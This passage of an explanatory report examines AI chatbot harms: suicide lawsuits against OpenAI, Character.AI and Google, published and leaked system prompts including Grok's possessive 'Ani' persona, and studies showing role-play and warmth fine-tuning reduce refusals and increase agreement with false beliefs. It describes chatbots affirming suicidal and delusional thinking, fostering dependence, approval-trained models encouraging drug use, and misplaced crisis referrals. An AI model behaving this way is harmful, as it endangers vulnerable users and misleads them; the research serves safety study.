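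In a different kind of case, a woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's answer that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. This defence depends on what the user disclosed, so it would be harder to make about someone whose messages OpenAI's system had flagged.

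Google faces similar suits over Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas, 36, first used Gemini for tasks such as shopping and writing. In March 2026 his father alleged that Gavalas came to believe Gemini was his sentient wife and killed himself to join it. Google said that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. In a case reported that November, Google faces allegations that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

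State governments have taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also say the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion are ways of making users dependent. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, and OpenAI will have to answer that suit in state court rather than federal court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

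These nine suits are weaker evidence about cause than their number suggests. The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one argument than to eight. A state can also win on a charge of misleading the public without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

### The same faults, with one exception

The table compares plaintiffs' allegations about design. The middle column covers Garcia's case, and its entry on memory comes from her US Senate testimony (Garcia, 2025). The right-hand column covers the first eight California cases against OpenAI.

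| Design feature | Character.AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A fictional lover who demanded fidelity; characters who insisted they were real people | Human-like mannerisms that conveyed empathy, with no assigned character |
| Memory | Captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids" | Stored intimate personal details |
| Agreement | Played along when a boy spoke of coming home to his lover | Mirrored and affirmed users' emotions, including suicidal and delusional thoughts |
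| Failure to end or escalate | No age check and no way to report problems | Pressed users to keep talking; in Raine's case, didn't act on flagged messages |

The persona is the only clear difference between the two columns. This would fit the idea that both kinds of product share most of their dangerous features, but the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people helped write both sets of complaints. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought Garcia's case and then most of the first cases against OpenAI. They acknowledge in their memorandum that the work on OpenAI was built largely on the Character.AI cases.

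The law also affects what plaintiffs emphasise. After Conway's ruling, a lawyer has good reason to blame a death on a chatbot's memory, mannerisms and missing safeguards, which a court may treat as product defects, rather than on particular sentences, which it may treat as expression. So a complaint's focus on design features doesn't establish that they contributed more to the death than the words did.

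### What a single case can establish

Court cases have an advantage over the tests described earlier because they involve real users. Setzer's conversations show that a character could act as a minor's lover outside an auditor's experiment, and they suggest a mechanism that researchers can test. A trial can also bring out internal documents that outside testers could not get, including evidence of how a company rewarded its models.

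In court filings, each side quotes the passages that help its case. Without the full record, nobody outside the case can tell whether an alarming reply was typical of months of conversation or a rare lapse.

Even a complete transcript wouldn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Setzer's anxiety and mood disorder might have been an effect of his use of Character.AI, a reason for it, or both. Losing his phone may also have contributed to his death. Habib's family tries to rule out other causes by citing his good health and a police investigation that found no family or emotional cause. That makes their account more plausible, but many people who die by suicide have no known diagnosis, so the lack of another explanation isn't strong evidence that the chatbot was the cause.

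A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and a product can be legally responsible for a death without being its only cause. A verdict against OpenAI would therefore show that ChatGPT probably contributed to one death, but not whether the same person would have been safer with Replika.

### Why counting lawsuits doesn't rank the products

By November 2025 the two legal groups had six cases pending against Character.AI and had filed or helped to file eight against OpenAI. By that count, ChatGPT looks slightly worse. Dividing by the number of users gives quite different answers depending on which users we count. The user figures come from the court papers. The Character.AI figures are the states' from October 2026, and the ChatGPT figures are OpenAI's from August 2025, since when ChatGPT has grown. The last row adds an invented assumption that all Character.AI users discuss personal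 matters, but only one in ten ChatGPT users do.

| Users counted | Character.AI, suits per million | ChatGPT, suits per million |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 0.30 (20 million a month) | 0.01 (700 million a week) |
| In the United States | 0.28 (21.6 million accounts) | 0.12 (67.7 million a week) |
| In the United States, discussing personal matters | 0.28 (21.6 million accounts) | 1.18 (6.8 million a week) |

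Character.AI looks about 26 times worse than ChatGPT in the first row and little more than twice as bad in the second, but ChatGPT looks about four times worse in the third. If only minors are counted, Character.AI looks worse again. Families of minors filed all six suits against Character.AI and two of the eight against OpenAI, while the survey cited earlier found that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. On those figures, Character.AI had about 20 times as many suits per teenage user.

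These figures don't measure danger. Some of the denominators count weekly users, some monthly users and some every account ever created. The main problem is that the numerators depend on who sues, which better user data wouldn't fix. A lawsuit requires a relative or survivor to find the conversations, suspect the chatbot and find a lawyer. Parents who search a dead child's phone are more likely to do this than the distant relatives of an isolated adult, and isolated adults may be the people companion apps attract. The two legal groups also said in their memorandum that they had several more families with unfiled claims against Character.AI and other chatbot makers, and were investigating dozens of potential claims against OpenAI.

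Many users will also die by suicide for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The world average is roughly nine suicides per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, we would expect about 63,000 deaths a year among 700 million ChatGPT users and 1,800 among 20 million Character.AI users, even if neither product had any effect. The true figures will differ because users aren't representative of the world's population. But with numbers this large, we can't tell from a few dozen lawsuits whether either product raises or lowers the suicide rate.

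The share of lawsuits involving general assistants is also likely to keep growing, whether or not they become safer. Character.AI has settled many of its cases, stopped open-ended chats with minors and gone bankrupt, so people have fewer reasons to sue it. OpenAI and Google have hundreds of millions of users and can afford to pay a large judgment.

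## What do published system prompts tell each product to do?

System prompts are more direct evidence of what companies wanted than the lawsuits are, and the known prompts differ sharply on user attachment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both instructed their assistants to avoid making users dependent, while the prompt that users extracted from Ani, Grok's animated companion, tells it to act as a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship. Claude's current prompt also includes detailed rules for responding to suicidal users, which Ani's lacks.

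### Where the texts come from

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for Claude's website and apps, dates them and keeps old versions online. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec guides training and isn't inserted at the start of each conversation, so it isn't a system prompt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a public reference point for understanding and criticising the company's choices.

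xAI has a public repository of prompts, which xAI describes as being for its Grok chat assistant and the Grok account on X. The description doesn't mention the companions, whose prompts became public in other ways. According to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*, an X user posted what they said were Ani's instructions on 14 July 2025, the day Elon Musk announced the feature. An undated repost, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, gives a long version.

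A month later, Grok's own website exposed the prompts for Ani, a therapist character and several others, as 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) lists coverage of the incident from 18 August. The exposure confirms that xAI had written a prompt for Ani, but not that every line of the July text is genuine. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* reports that some of the other characters were prototypes, so users may never have met them in that form.

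*Character Book*, Character.AI's guide for users who write its characters, describes a quick mode for making a character in under a minute and an advanced mode with more powerful tools. Few of these users will have planned how their character should respond to a suicidal stranger.

### How the instructions compare

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Ani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date | Anthropic published these prompts, August 2025 to November 2026 | OpenAI published this guidance, October and December 2025 | Users extracted this prompt, July 2025 |
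| Relationship to seek | Warm and kind, but willing to disagree | Supportive, while keeping users connected to other people | A "crazy in love" girlfriend |
| Exclusivity or jealousy | Don't foster over-reliance (June 2026, since dropped); don't ask a departing user to stay | Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | Be extremely jealous and possessive |
| User in crisis | Put wellbeing before the task and offer sources of help | Acknowledge feelings, don't reinforce harmful beliefs, guide people to help | No instruction |
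| Leaving the role | Break character if the user's wellbeing needs it (August 2025, absent from later prompts) | Take extra care with romantic role-play for under-18s | Don't "behave like an assistant" |

Claude's instructions have changed a good deal. The August 2025 prompt appears in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), a Spanish edition of a page that gives the prompt in English. The prompt didn't mention suicide. Claude was instructed to keep track of when it was role-playing, and to break character if the person's wellbeing required it or if a long role-play was causing confusion about what Claude was.

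The emphasis had changed by June 2026, when the prompt for a newer model, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), contained several rules on suicide and self-harm but none about breaking character. A paragraph on dependence also barred Claude from asking people to keep talking to it or thanking them merely for reaching out.

Anthropic removed that paragraph within three months. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lacks it, but adds a rule against telling people that self-harm works or helps, even when they say it does. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, published an automated summary of the changes that listed the dropped rules on dependence. The new prompt keeps a narrower rule that Claude mustn't ask people to stay when they are ready to leave. The prompt alone doesn't show whether Anthropic loosened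 its policy or trained the behaviour into the model and no longer needed the rules.

The November 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude to put a distressed person's wellbeing ahead of the task they set, on the grounds that a "fluent and on-topic response" can still do harm. When someone is clearly in crisis, Claude can offer sources of help directly. It should not ask safety-assessment questions, which clinicians use to judge how much danger a person is in. With minors, the prompt forbids romantic content and anything that encourages secrecy with an adult or isolation from trusted adults. Several Character.AI characters did these things in the ParentsTogether Action test.

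OpenAI's guidance on attachment is broader. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe on the October 2025 update to the Model Spec, which added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world and extended the self-harm section to cover delusions and mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says ChatGPT should guide people towards friends, family or a professional when appropriate. In December, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* described extra care for under-18s around self-harm, romantic role-play and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

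The section on real-world ties is "root-level", meaning that neither users nor companies building on the model are supposed to be able to override it. Under this rule, a start-up shouldn't be able to turn an OpenAI model into a companion that cuts users off from their friends.

xAI asked for something close to the opposite. Ani's prompt describes a "possessive" 22-year-old who expects the user's undivided adoration and shouts expletives when jealous. She is to start sexual talk most of the time, and to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic, because such questions feel "unnatural". This removes one of the few points at which an unwilling or distressed user might easily say so. The prompt contains nothing about the user's age, self-harm or other relationships.

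Near the end, however, the same prompt specifies "a concise, voice-based AI assistant". xAI probably added the girlfriend persona to its existing instructions for Grok's voice mode. In use, the girlfriend persona was more noticeable. In *I tried Grok’s new companion feature*, a Tom's Guide reporter returned to the app after a break, and Ani complained that time moved slowly without them.

*Grok Personas*, a collection of extracted prompts, includes one for a less romantic character, labelled "Not a Therapist". The prompt describes Grok as a "compassionate, empathetic, and professional AI therapist", but users saw a notice that Grok was not a therapist, as iwirednews' *Grok cant decide if its therapist companion is a therapist or not* (2025) pointed out. Posing as a clinician would be a boundary failure on any product, and xAI's prompt explicitly asked for much of this behavior.

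### When staying in character conflicts with getting help

A model processes all the instructions in a system prompt together with the conversation and produces a reply that fits them as well as it can, unlike ordinary program code, in which a rule either applies or doesn't. When two instructions conflict, the result depends on their wording, the rest of the conversation, and what training has taught the model to favour.

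Suppose a company instructs its AI companion to always stay in character as a devoted, possessive girlfriend called Juno, and to refer anyone in crisis to help. In most conversations, it can follow both instructions. But they can conflict when a man who has talked to Juno every night for months writes that he can't see himself being here next week, and that she is the only one he wants to tell.

A model that follows the first instruction might reply, "I'm glad you came to me. I don't want to share you with anyone, so stay here and talk to me all night." That reply keeps him away from other people when he most needs them. A model that follows the second might reply, "I'm an AI, and I'm worried by what you've written. A crisis line can talk to you right now. Who could come and be with you tonight?" This reply drops the persona of the girlfriend he thought he was talking to.

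Juno could beg him to call someone without leaving the role, as a loving girlfriend would, so long as she stopped being possessive. There is a reasonable case for this compromise, because some people who had used chatbots in a crisis found referrals distressing, and a lover who abruptly drops the role to give him a helpline number could feel like one more person leaving. But if Juno stays in character, he may go on believing that someone is waiting up for him and could come over if things got worse. I would be wary of leaving that belief in place.

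Staying in character can also keep the model from recognising a crisis, as may have happened with Sewell Setzer's last message to the Daenerys character. A companion told to leave the role only when it detects danger may never leave it, because the warning can have an innocent meaning within the role-play.

Companies can reduce the conflict by stating which instruction takes priority. Anthropic's August 2025 prompt did this directly by putting the person's wellbeing above the role. Its November 2026 rule probably has the same effect if role-play counts as the task the person set. Ani's prompt has no instruction that competes with the role, so any protection would have to come from elsewhere.

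xAI has found that a line about engagement can win such a conflict. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, the company ran tests to identify which instructions were responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces its account, which blamed three lines, including one that asked Grok to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". In some circumstances, xAI wrote, they led Grok to "ignore its core values" to make a reply engaging. These were public posts, many about politics, so the incident doesn't show how Grok would treat a suicidal user. But the prompt for one of the characters exposed a month later, a conspiracy theorist, again included an instruction to keep the human engaged.

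### What a prompt can't show

Even a published prompt may be incomplete. Claude Fable 5.1 described rules to Willison for ending abusive conversations, but its published prompt didn't contain them. Claude attributed them to extra instructions that Anthropic adds for particular features, including memory. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but it would be odd for Claude to invent such specific rules. Willison also found that one of the lines xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts.

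Readers can also learn little about a product's training from its prompt. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) plays a large part in training Claude, although Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model to discourage exclusive attachment. Either company could delete a prompt line that asks for behaviour it has already trained and still see much of that behaviour.

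Some safeguards are separate from the system prompt. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a small model that scans conversations on Claude's website for signs of suicide or self-harm risk, so that the product can direct people to support. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes human reviewers for conversations in which users plan to harm others. Ani's prompt doesn't mention suicide, but that doesn't prove Grok would do nothing, because xAI could have put a safeguard in the model or around it.

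Still, there is good evidence that prompts affect crisis handling. In its safety report on Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the website's system prompt had largely fixed this and some child-safety problems. But Anthropic's *System prompts* states that system prompt updates don't apply to the API, through which other companies use Claude. A start-up that built a companion on Fable 5 would have got the weaker behaviour without the fix, unless it wrote its own. This is a concrete case of the missing safeguards that the RAND-led comparison of websites and APIs could only suggest.

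Models don't always follow their system prompts. Grok has a companion for younger users called Good Rudi. Common Sense Media reported in *Grok and @grok on X* that, in long conversations, Good Rudi began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and let teenagers reach sexual role-play. It is very unlikely that xAI had asked for that. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". Measuring how closely models follow their prompts requires experiments that change the prompt and keep the model the same.

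The available prompts are also a skewed sample. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a 2025 news report, found that xAI and Anthropic were two of the only major companies to have made theirs public. xAI began publishing its prompts only after what it called an unauthorised change led Grok to post unprompted about "white genocide". A company that expects outsiders to read its prompt has a reason to write it carefully. Leaked prompts are skewed the other way, because a prompt for a jealous anime girlfriend gets far more attention than one for a considerate friend. Comparing Claude's prompt, which Anthropic chose to publish, with Ani's, which xAI did not, may well overstate the difference between a typical assistant and a typical companion.

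## Does training a model to play a role or sound warm make it less safe?

Both kinds of training can make a model less safe, but in different ways. Existing models retrained to play characters refused fewer harmful requests, while those retrained to sound warm made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Researchers still disagree about how much of this comes from the persona and how much from retraining a finished model on almost anything. The researchers controlled the training themselves, so these experiments are evidence of what training does, which the published prompts are not.

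### Training a model to be a character

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small general model from Meta, each on questions and answers in the voice of a different character. They sent every version the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of plainly harmful requests, and had GPT-4o judge which replies were refusals. The original model refused 98.46% of the requests, while the character versions refused 74.78% on average. One version justified a harmful act in the playful voice of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*.

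Refusal rates varied widely between characters, and villains did worst. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.50% of harmful requests, and the version trained as Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* refused 44.70%. The versions trained as Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.90% and 94.00%, respectively.

The effect also varies by model. When Zhao and colleagues trained three models on ten of the roles, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell by 22 percentage points for Llama-3, 11 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and six for Google's Gemma-2-9B. The best-known result comes from Llama-3, the model with the largest drop. All three models are small, and the paper leaves open whether larger ones would show similar drops.

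### How SaRFT limits the damage

Zhao and colleagues also developed a repair, safety-aware role-play fine-tuning (SaRFT). For each character, it picks out the training examples most likely to weaken safety, and limits how far the model can change on those examples. It works in five steps:

1. Give the original model a system prompt that describes the character. This "role" version behaves a little like the character without any training.
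2. Add instructions to behave unsafely to the same prompt, which produces an "unsafe" version.
3. Take each training example, made up of a request *x* and an answer *y*, and score it twice: *s*(role) = log [*P*(role) / *P*(original)] and *s*(unsafe) = log [*P*(unsafe) / *P*(original)]. Each *P* is the probability that a version of the model would answer *x* with *y*. The original has no system prompt.
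4. Mark the example as "harmful" if *s*(unsafe) is higher than *s*(role). The original's probability appears in both scores and cancels out, so this amounts to asking whether the unsafe version is more likely than the role version to give that answer.
5. Train on all the examples, including the marked ones, to minimise *L* = *L*(CE) + *λL*(KL). The first term is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the character's answers. The second measures how far the model has drifted from the original on the marked examples, and *λ* sets how heavily that drift counts.

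An example can be marked without mentioning anything dangerous. Gaston's marked lines were mostly more abrasive and exaggerated than his others. SaRFT marked 41.27% of Gaston's examples but only 19.67% of Hawking's, so it restrains villains more.

Across the ten roles, Llama-3 refused 92.50% of AdvBench requests after SaRFT, compared with 76.40% after ordinary role-play training, and it played the characters slightly better. When Zhao and colleagues applied SaRFT's penalty for drifting from the original model to randomly chosen examples instead, the model refused 87.25%, which kept about two-thirds of the improvement in refusals. Applying the penalty to examples that SaRFT had judged harmless gave 86.50%. Most of the protection apparently comes from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on some of the data. Choosing the examples well adds about five points and preserves more of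 the role-playing.

SaRFT did less to restore resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Llama-3 refused 78.80% of these before role-play training, 46.10% after ordinary role-play training, and 62.48% after SaRFT.

### Is role-play to blame, or any retraining?

Retraining a model on harmless material can also weaken its refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school mathematics problems made two small models substantially less safe, although training on harmful data did more damage. Developers often fine-tune on data that contains no harmful requests or refusals, so nothing in the new training reinforces refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that this disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. That would explain both why the model loses refusals and why developers can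 recover them.

Zhao and colleagues had no comparison model trained on a similar amount of ordinary text, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point fall ordinary text would also have caused. But retraining alone is a poor explanation for the gap between characters, because the same model, after the same procedure, refused 94% of harmful requests as Queen Catherine and less than a quarter as Freddy Krueger. Unless the characters' training sets differed in some other important way, such as length, most of the drop in refusals as Krueger must come from the kind of character he is.

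Some role-play training makes models refuse more. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose score for refusing adversarial requests rose from 42.49 to 73.51 after training on role-play data. The report credits this data with teaching the model to refuse in high-risk dialogues, though the model started far below Llama-3 and so had more room to improve. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a model to take on a safety-minded role as a defence against jailbreaks. The danger of role-play training therefore seems to depend on the character and on how it responds to harmful requests in the training data. A companion trained on thousands of conversations in which a devoted partner never says no would be worrying, even if none of those conversations was harmful.

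Characters created by a prompt may fade as a conversation goes on. *Persistent Personas* (2025) compared models assigned personas with the same models without them. At the start of a conversation, the personas complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the ordinary models did. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like the ordinary models. A character trained into the model's weights might not fade this way.

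### Training a model to sound warm

A companion can be warm without playing a particular character. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to change a model's manner without changing its identity as an AI assistant. They took 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound as if they came from the user's closest friend, with instructions to preserve every fact. The conversations included refusals so that the training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing.

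The researchers trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. They tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

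Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence or two to the questions to express a user's feeling, a mistaken belief or both. In one example, a user who was feeling down asked whether the Earth was flat and said they thought it was. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
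|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| Any of three emotions (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness was the only emotion that significantly widened the gap. This is a concern for companion apps because sad people are among those most likely to want a warm reply.

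The 7.43-point average is a better guide to how warmth training affected answers to ordinary questions than the much larger effect given in the abstract, an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), announcing the study for the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise wrote that warm chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate". The average increases on the four tests ranged only from 4.9 to 8.6 points. The paper doesn't explain the abstract's range, which presumably reflects the worst combinations of model, test and added sentences.

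### Ruling out other causes

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether retraining had damaged the warm models, which could explain their extra errors. On tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest, Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused AdvBench's harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only slightly, to 6.99 points.

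For the most important control, *cold fine-tuning*, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in the same conversations to be terse and unemotional, then trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from three points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', and they made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition. The earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included this control for only two models. The third, GPT-4o, is a slightly weaker comparison because its cold training was unstable and needed a lower learning rate (which sets how much the model changes at each step) than its warm training did.

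The researchers also tested three models without warmth training, asking for warmth in the system prompt instead. Errors rose here too, but by less and not consistently. Performance fell most when users stated false beliefs, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. A company that only writes a friendly prompt therefore runs some of the same risk, though probably less.

The results from cold training show that retraining on these conversations doesn't cause the damage by itself. They don't quite isolate the effect of warmth, because cold replies are terse, and terse replies may suit factual tests better than ordinary ones do. A model trained on the same conversations without any rewriting would be a fairer comparison.

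### The challenge to the warmth result

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and used three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. Both versions got worse, and on many tests training on the original replies did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones.

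Three of their tests cover the same subjects as those in the Oxford study: general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine. Averaged over these tests and the three models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the plain replies and by 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops to training the models on long chats but testing them on single questions.

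This is a serious objection to the 7.43-point average, but it's hard to reconcile with the cold models, which were trained on the same kind of chats and got only a little worse. The size of the models may explain part of the difference. Shi and colleagues trained models of around eight billion parameters on nearly ten times as many conversations, while the smallest model in the cold experiment had 32 billion. In the Oxford study, too, only the smallest model lost general knowledge. The most useful next experiment would be to train a large model on the unrewritten replies, which neither team did.

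The objection is much weaker against the finding on false beliefs. Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with questions of opinion. Their models already sided with the user on these at least 93% of the time before any retraining, so the test couldn't have detected much harm from warmth.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some support to the original worry. Shi and colleagues trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. One version used a warm tone throughout. The other matched its tone to the situation: firm when users pressed it to agree, professional about medicine and warm about emotional problems. With training data that resembled the tests, warmth barely lowered scores on the three factual tests. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm version did worse than both the original model and the version that varied its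 tone.

| Share of honest answers under pressure | Original | Warm throughout | Tone fitted to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The pattern isn't consistent across the paper. In the experiment with long chats, the warm versions were more honest on this test than the versions trained on plain replies. In a preliminary trial, a model rewarded for empathy became more empathetic but recalled fewer facts and was less honest. The researchers fairly conclude that warmth is neither uniformly good nor bad, but their title goes further than their results, since warmth did sometimes make honesty worse.

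The effects of warm prompts also varied by model. The prompt from the Oxford study reduced GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score from 73.2% to 62.0%. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its medical reasoning score.

The most capable model in any of these training experiments was GPT-4o, from 2024, so none of them tested a current frontier model. Leading companies probably have better ways of combining warmth with accuracy. The results from small models still matter, though, because a start-up making a companion can easily retrain one using the same methods.

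### Why tests of refusal can miss the problem

The role-play and warmth studies both used AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, and both included an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Role-play training cut refusals by 24 points. Warmth training left refusals roughly unchanged but increased factual errors. A company that checked its new companion only with AdvBench would therefore have noticed a problem with a model trained to play Freddy Krueger but missed the factual errors of one trained to sound warm.

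Refusal tests consist of requests that a model should decline, so they don't detect the warm model's errors. A user who says the Earth is flat hasn't asked for anything forbidden, and the safe reply is to disagree rather than refuse. Someone who says that their family would be better off without them hasn't made a request to refuse either, and the dangerous reply is to gently accept that belief.

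The two kinds of training may cause some of the same problems. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether their characters agreed with users' false beliefs, so role-play training may also make models less truthful. Warmth training may weaken refusals under some conditions. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) repeated the Oxford team's warm rewriting with four small models and sent each 300 harmful requests.

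| Share of harmful requests that succeeded | Original | After warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.00% | 51.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.33% | 49.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.67% | 36.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.67% | 56.33% |

Cheung and Yang say that warmth training weakens safety, but two of their models became safer by this measure. The scoring was crude because it counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of about 30 phrases, including "I'm sorry". If a warm model said "I'm sorry" about the user's troubles and then answered the harmful request, its reply would have counted as a refusal. The training was also more forceful than in the Oxford study, with a learning rate 20 times as high. The results are a reason to check refusals after warmth training, but they don't overturn the finding that milder training left refusals intact.

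Training on some existing collections of empathetic conversation weakened refusals more than training on the warm rewrites did. After training on EmpatheticDialogues, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 75% of the harmful requests, up from 40%. Companion makers are more likely to use material like this than rewritten answers about computer code, so the Oxford study may understate the risk to refusals in real products.

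In most warm training data, a friendly user gets a friendly answer, and few replies are warm while still setting a limit. Cheung and Yang suspect that this is why warmth training makes models less safe. They rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the replies to be calm and kind without giving way. All four models then complied with fewer of the 300 requests than after ordinary warmth training, although two still complied slightly more often than the original models. All four still sounded warmer than the originals, so at least some of the loss of safety was avoidable.

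### From factual questions to a crisis

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that giving a wrong answer about the shape of the Earth is very different from handling a suicidal conversation. They say their results could understate the harm, because they trained the models on general conversations and training on more intimate ones might do more. The results could also overstate it, because real users may seldom combine a sad disclosure, a false belief and a factual question in one message. The researchers also found early signs that warm models wrongly affirm users more often when giving personal advice.

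The failure most likely to carry over to crises is agreement with a false belief, since crises often involve one. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested models with 30 simulated users based on 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. It paired each delusional conversation with a similar one in which the user was distressed but not deluded. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B identified the risk to the distressed user and intervened, but when the user was also deluded, its replies followed the logic of the delusion. The model had no warmth training, so the example shows only that a model can handle open distress properly and still fail to challenge a false belief. Warmth training could plausibly make this failure more common, since it made the Oxford models more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

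Emotional wording can also make a model too cautious. Shi and colleagues added expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to ordinary test questions. The original Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on medical reasoning dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent users to crisis support instead of answering. The version trained to be warm on matching data lost only four points. Some extra errors on emotional questions may therefore come from misplaced caution rather than flattery, and such caution would be much less harmful in a real crisis.

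*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained for role-play in simulated crises. The researchers wrote 2,160 scenarios based on 18 real cases, covering suicide, psychosis, addiction and other harms, and sent the same user messages to four models. One was Euryale, a community-made version of Llama 3.3 70B that people use for companions and role-play. None of the models had a system prompt, so any differences had to come from the models themselves.

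Euryale did worst overall. In the suicide scenarios, GPT-5-mini judged that 58.7% of Euryale's replies made the situation worse, while 91.9% of GPT-5's made it better. Over the first four stages of the crises, GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76.4% to 93.0%, but Euryale's stayed at about 26%. Similarly, among the public products, GPT-5.5 became safer as the user's danger became clearer, but the companions didn't.

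Archiwaranguprok and colleagues didn't test Llama 3.3 70B without Euryale's role-play training, so we can't tell whether that training caused Euryale's poor results. They could also come from retraining in general or from weaknesses that Llama 3.3 already had. The other Llama in the study, Llama 4 Maverick, also did poorly on psychosis and homicide, but it is a different model. Sending the same suicide scenarios to Llama 3.3 and Euryale would help separate these explanations, and anyone could do it because both models are free to download.

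## Does training on users' approval endanger vulnerable people?

Training on users' approval can endanger vulnerable people, and companies have trained both persona products and general assistants this way. In one simulation, a model trained on users' approval learned to encourage drug use and violence, but only with users who would respond favorably. A similar reward helped make an April 2025 update to ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. But the assistants that respond best to suicidal users have also had helpfulness training, so the danger depends on whose approval is rewarded and what they approve of.

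### How a reward changes replies

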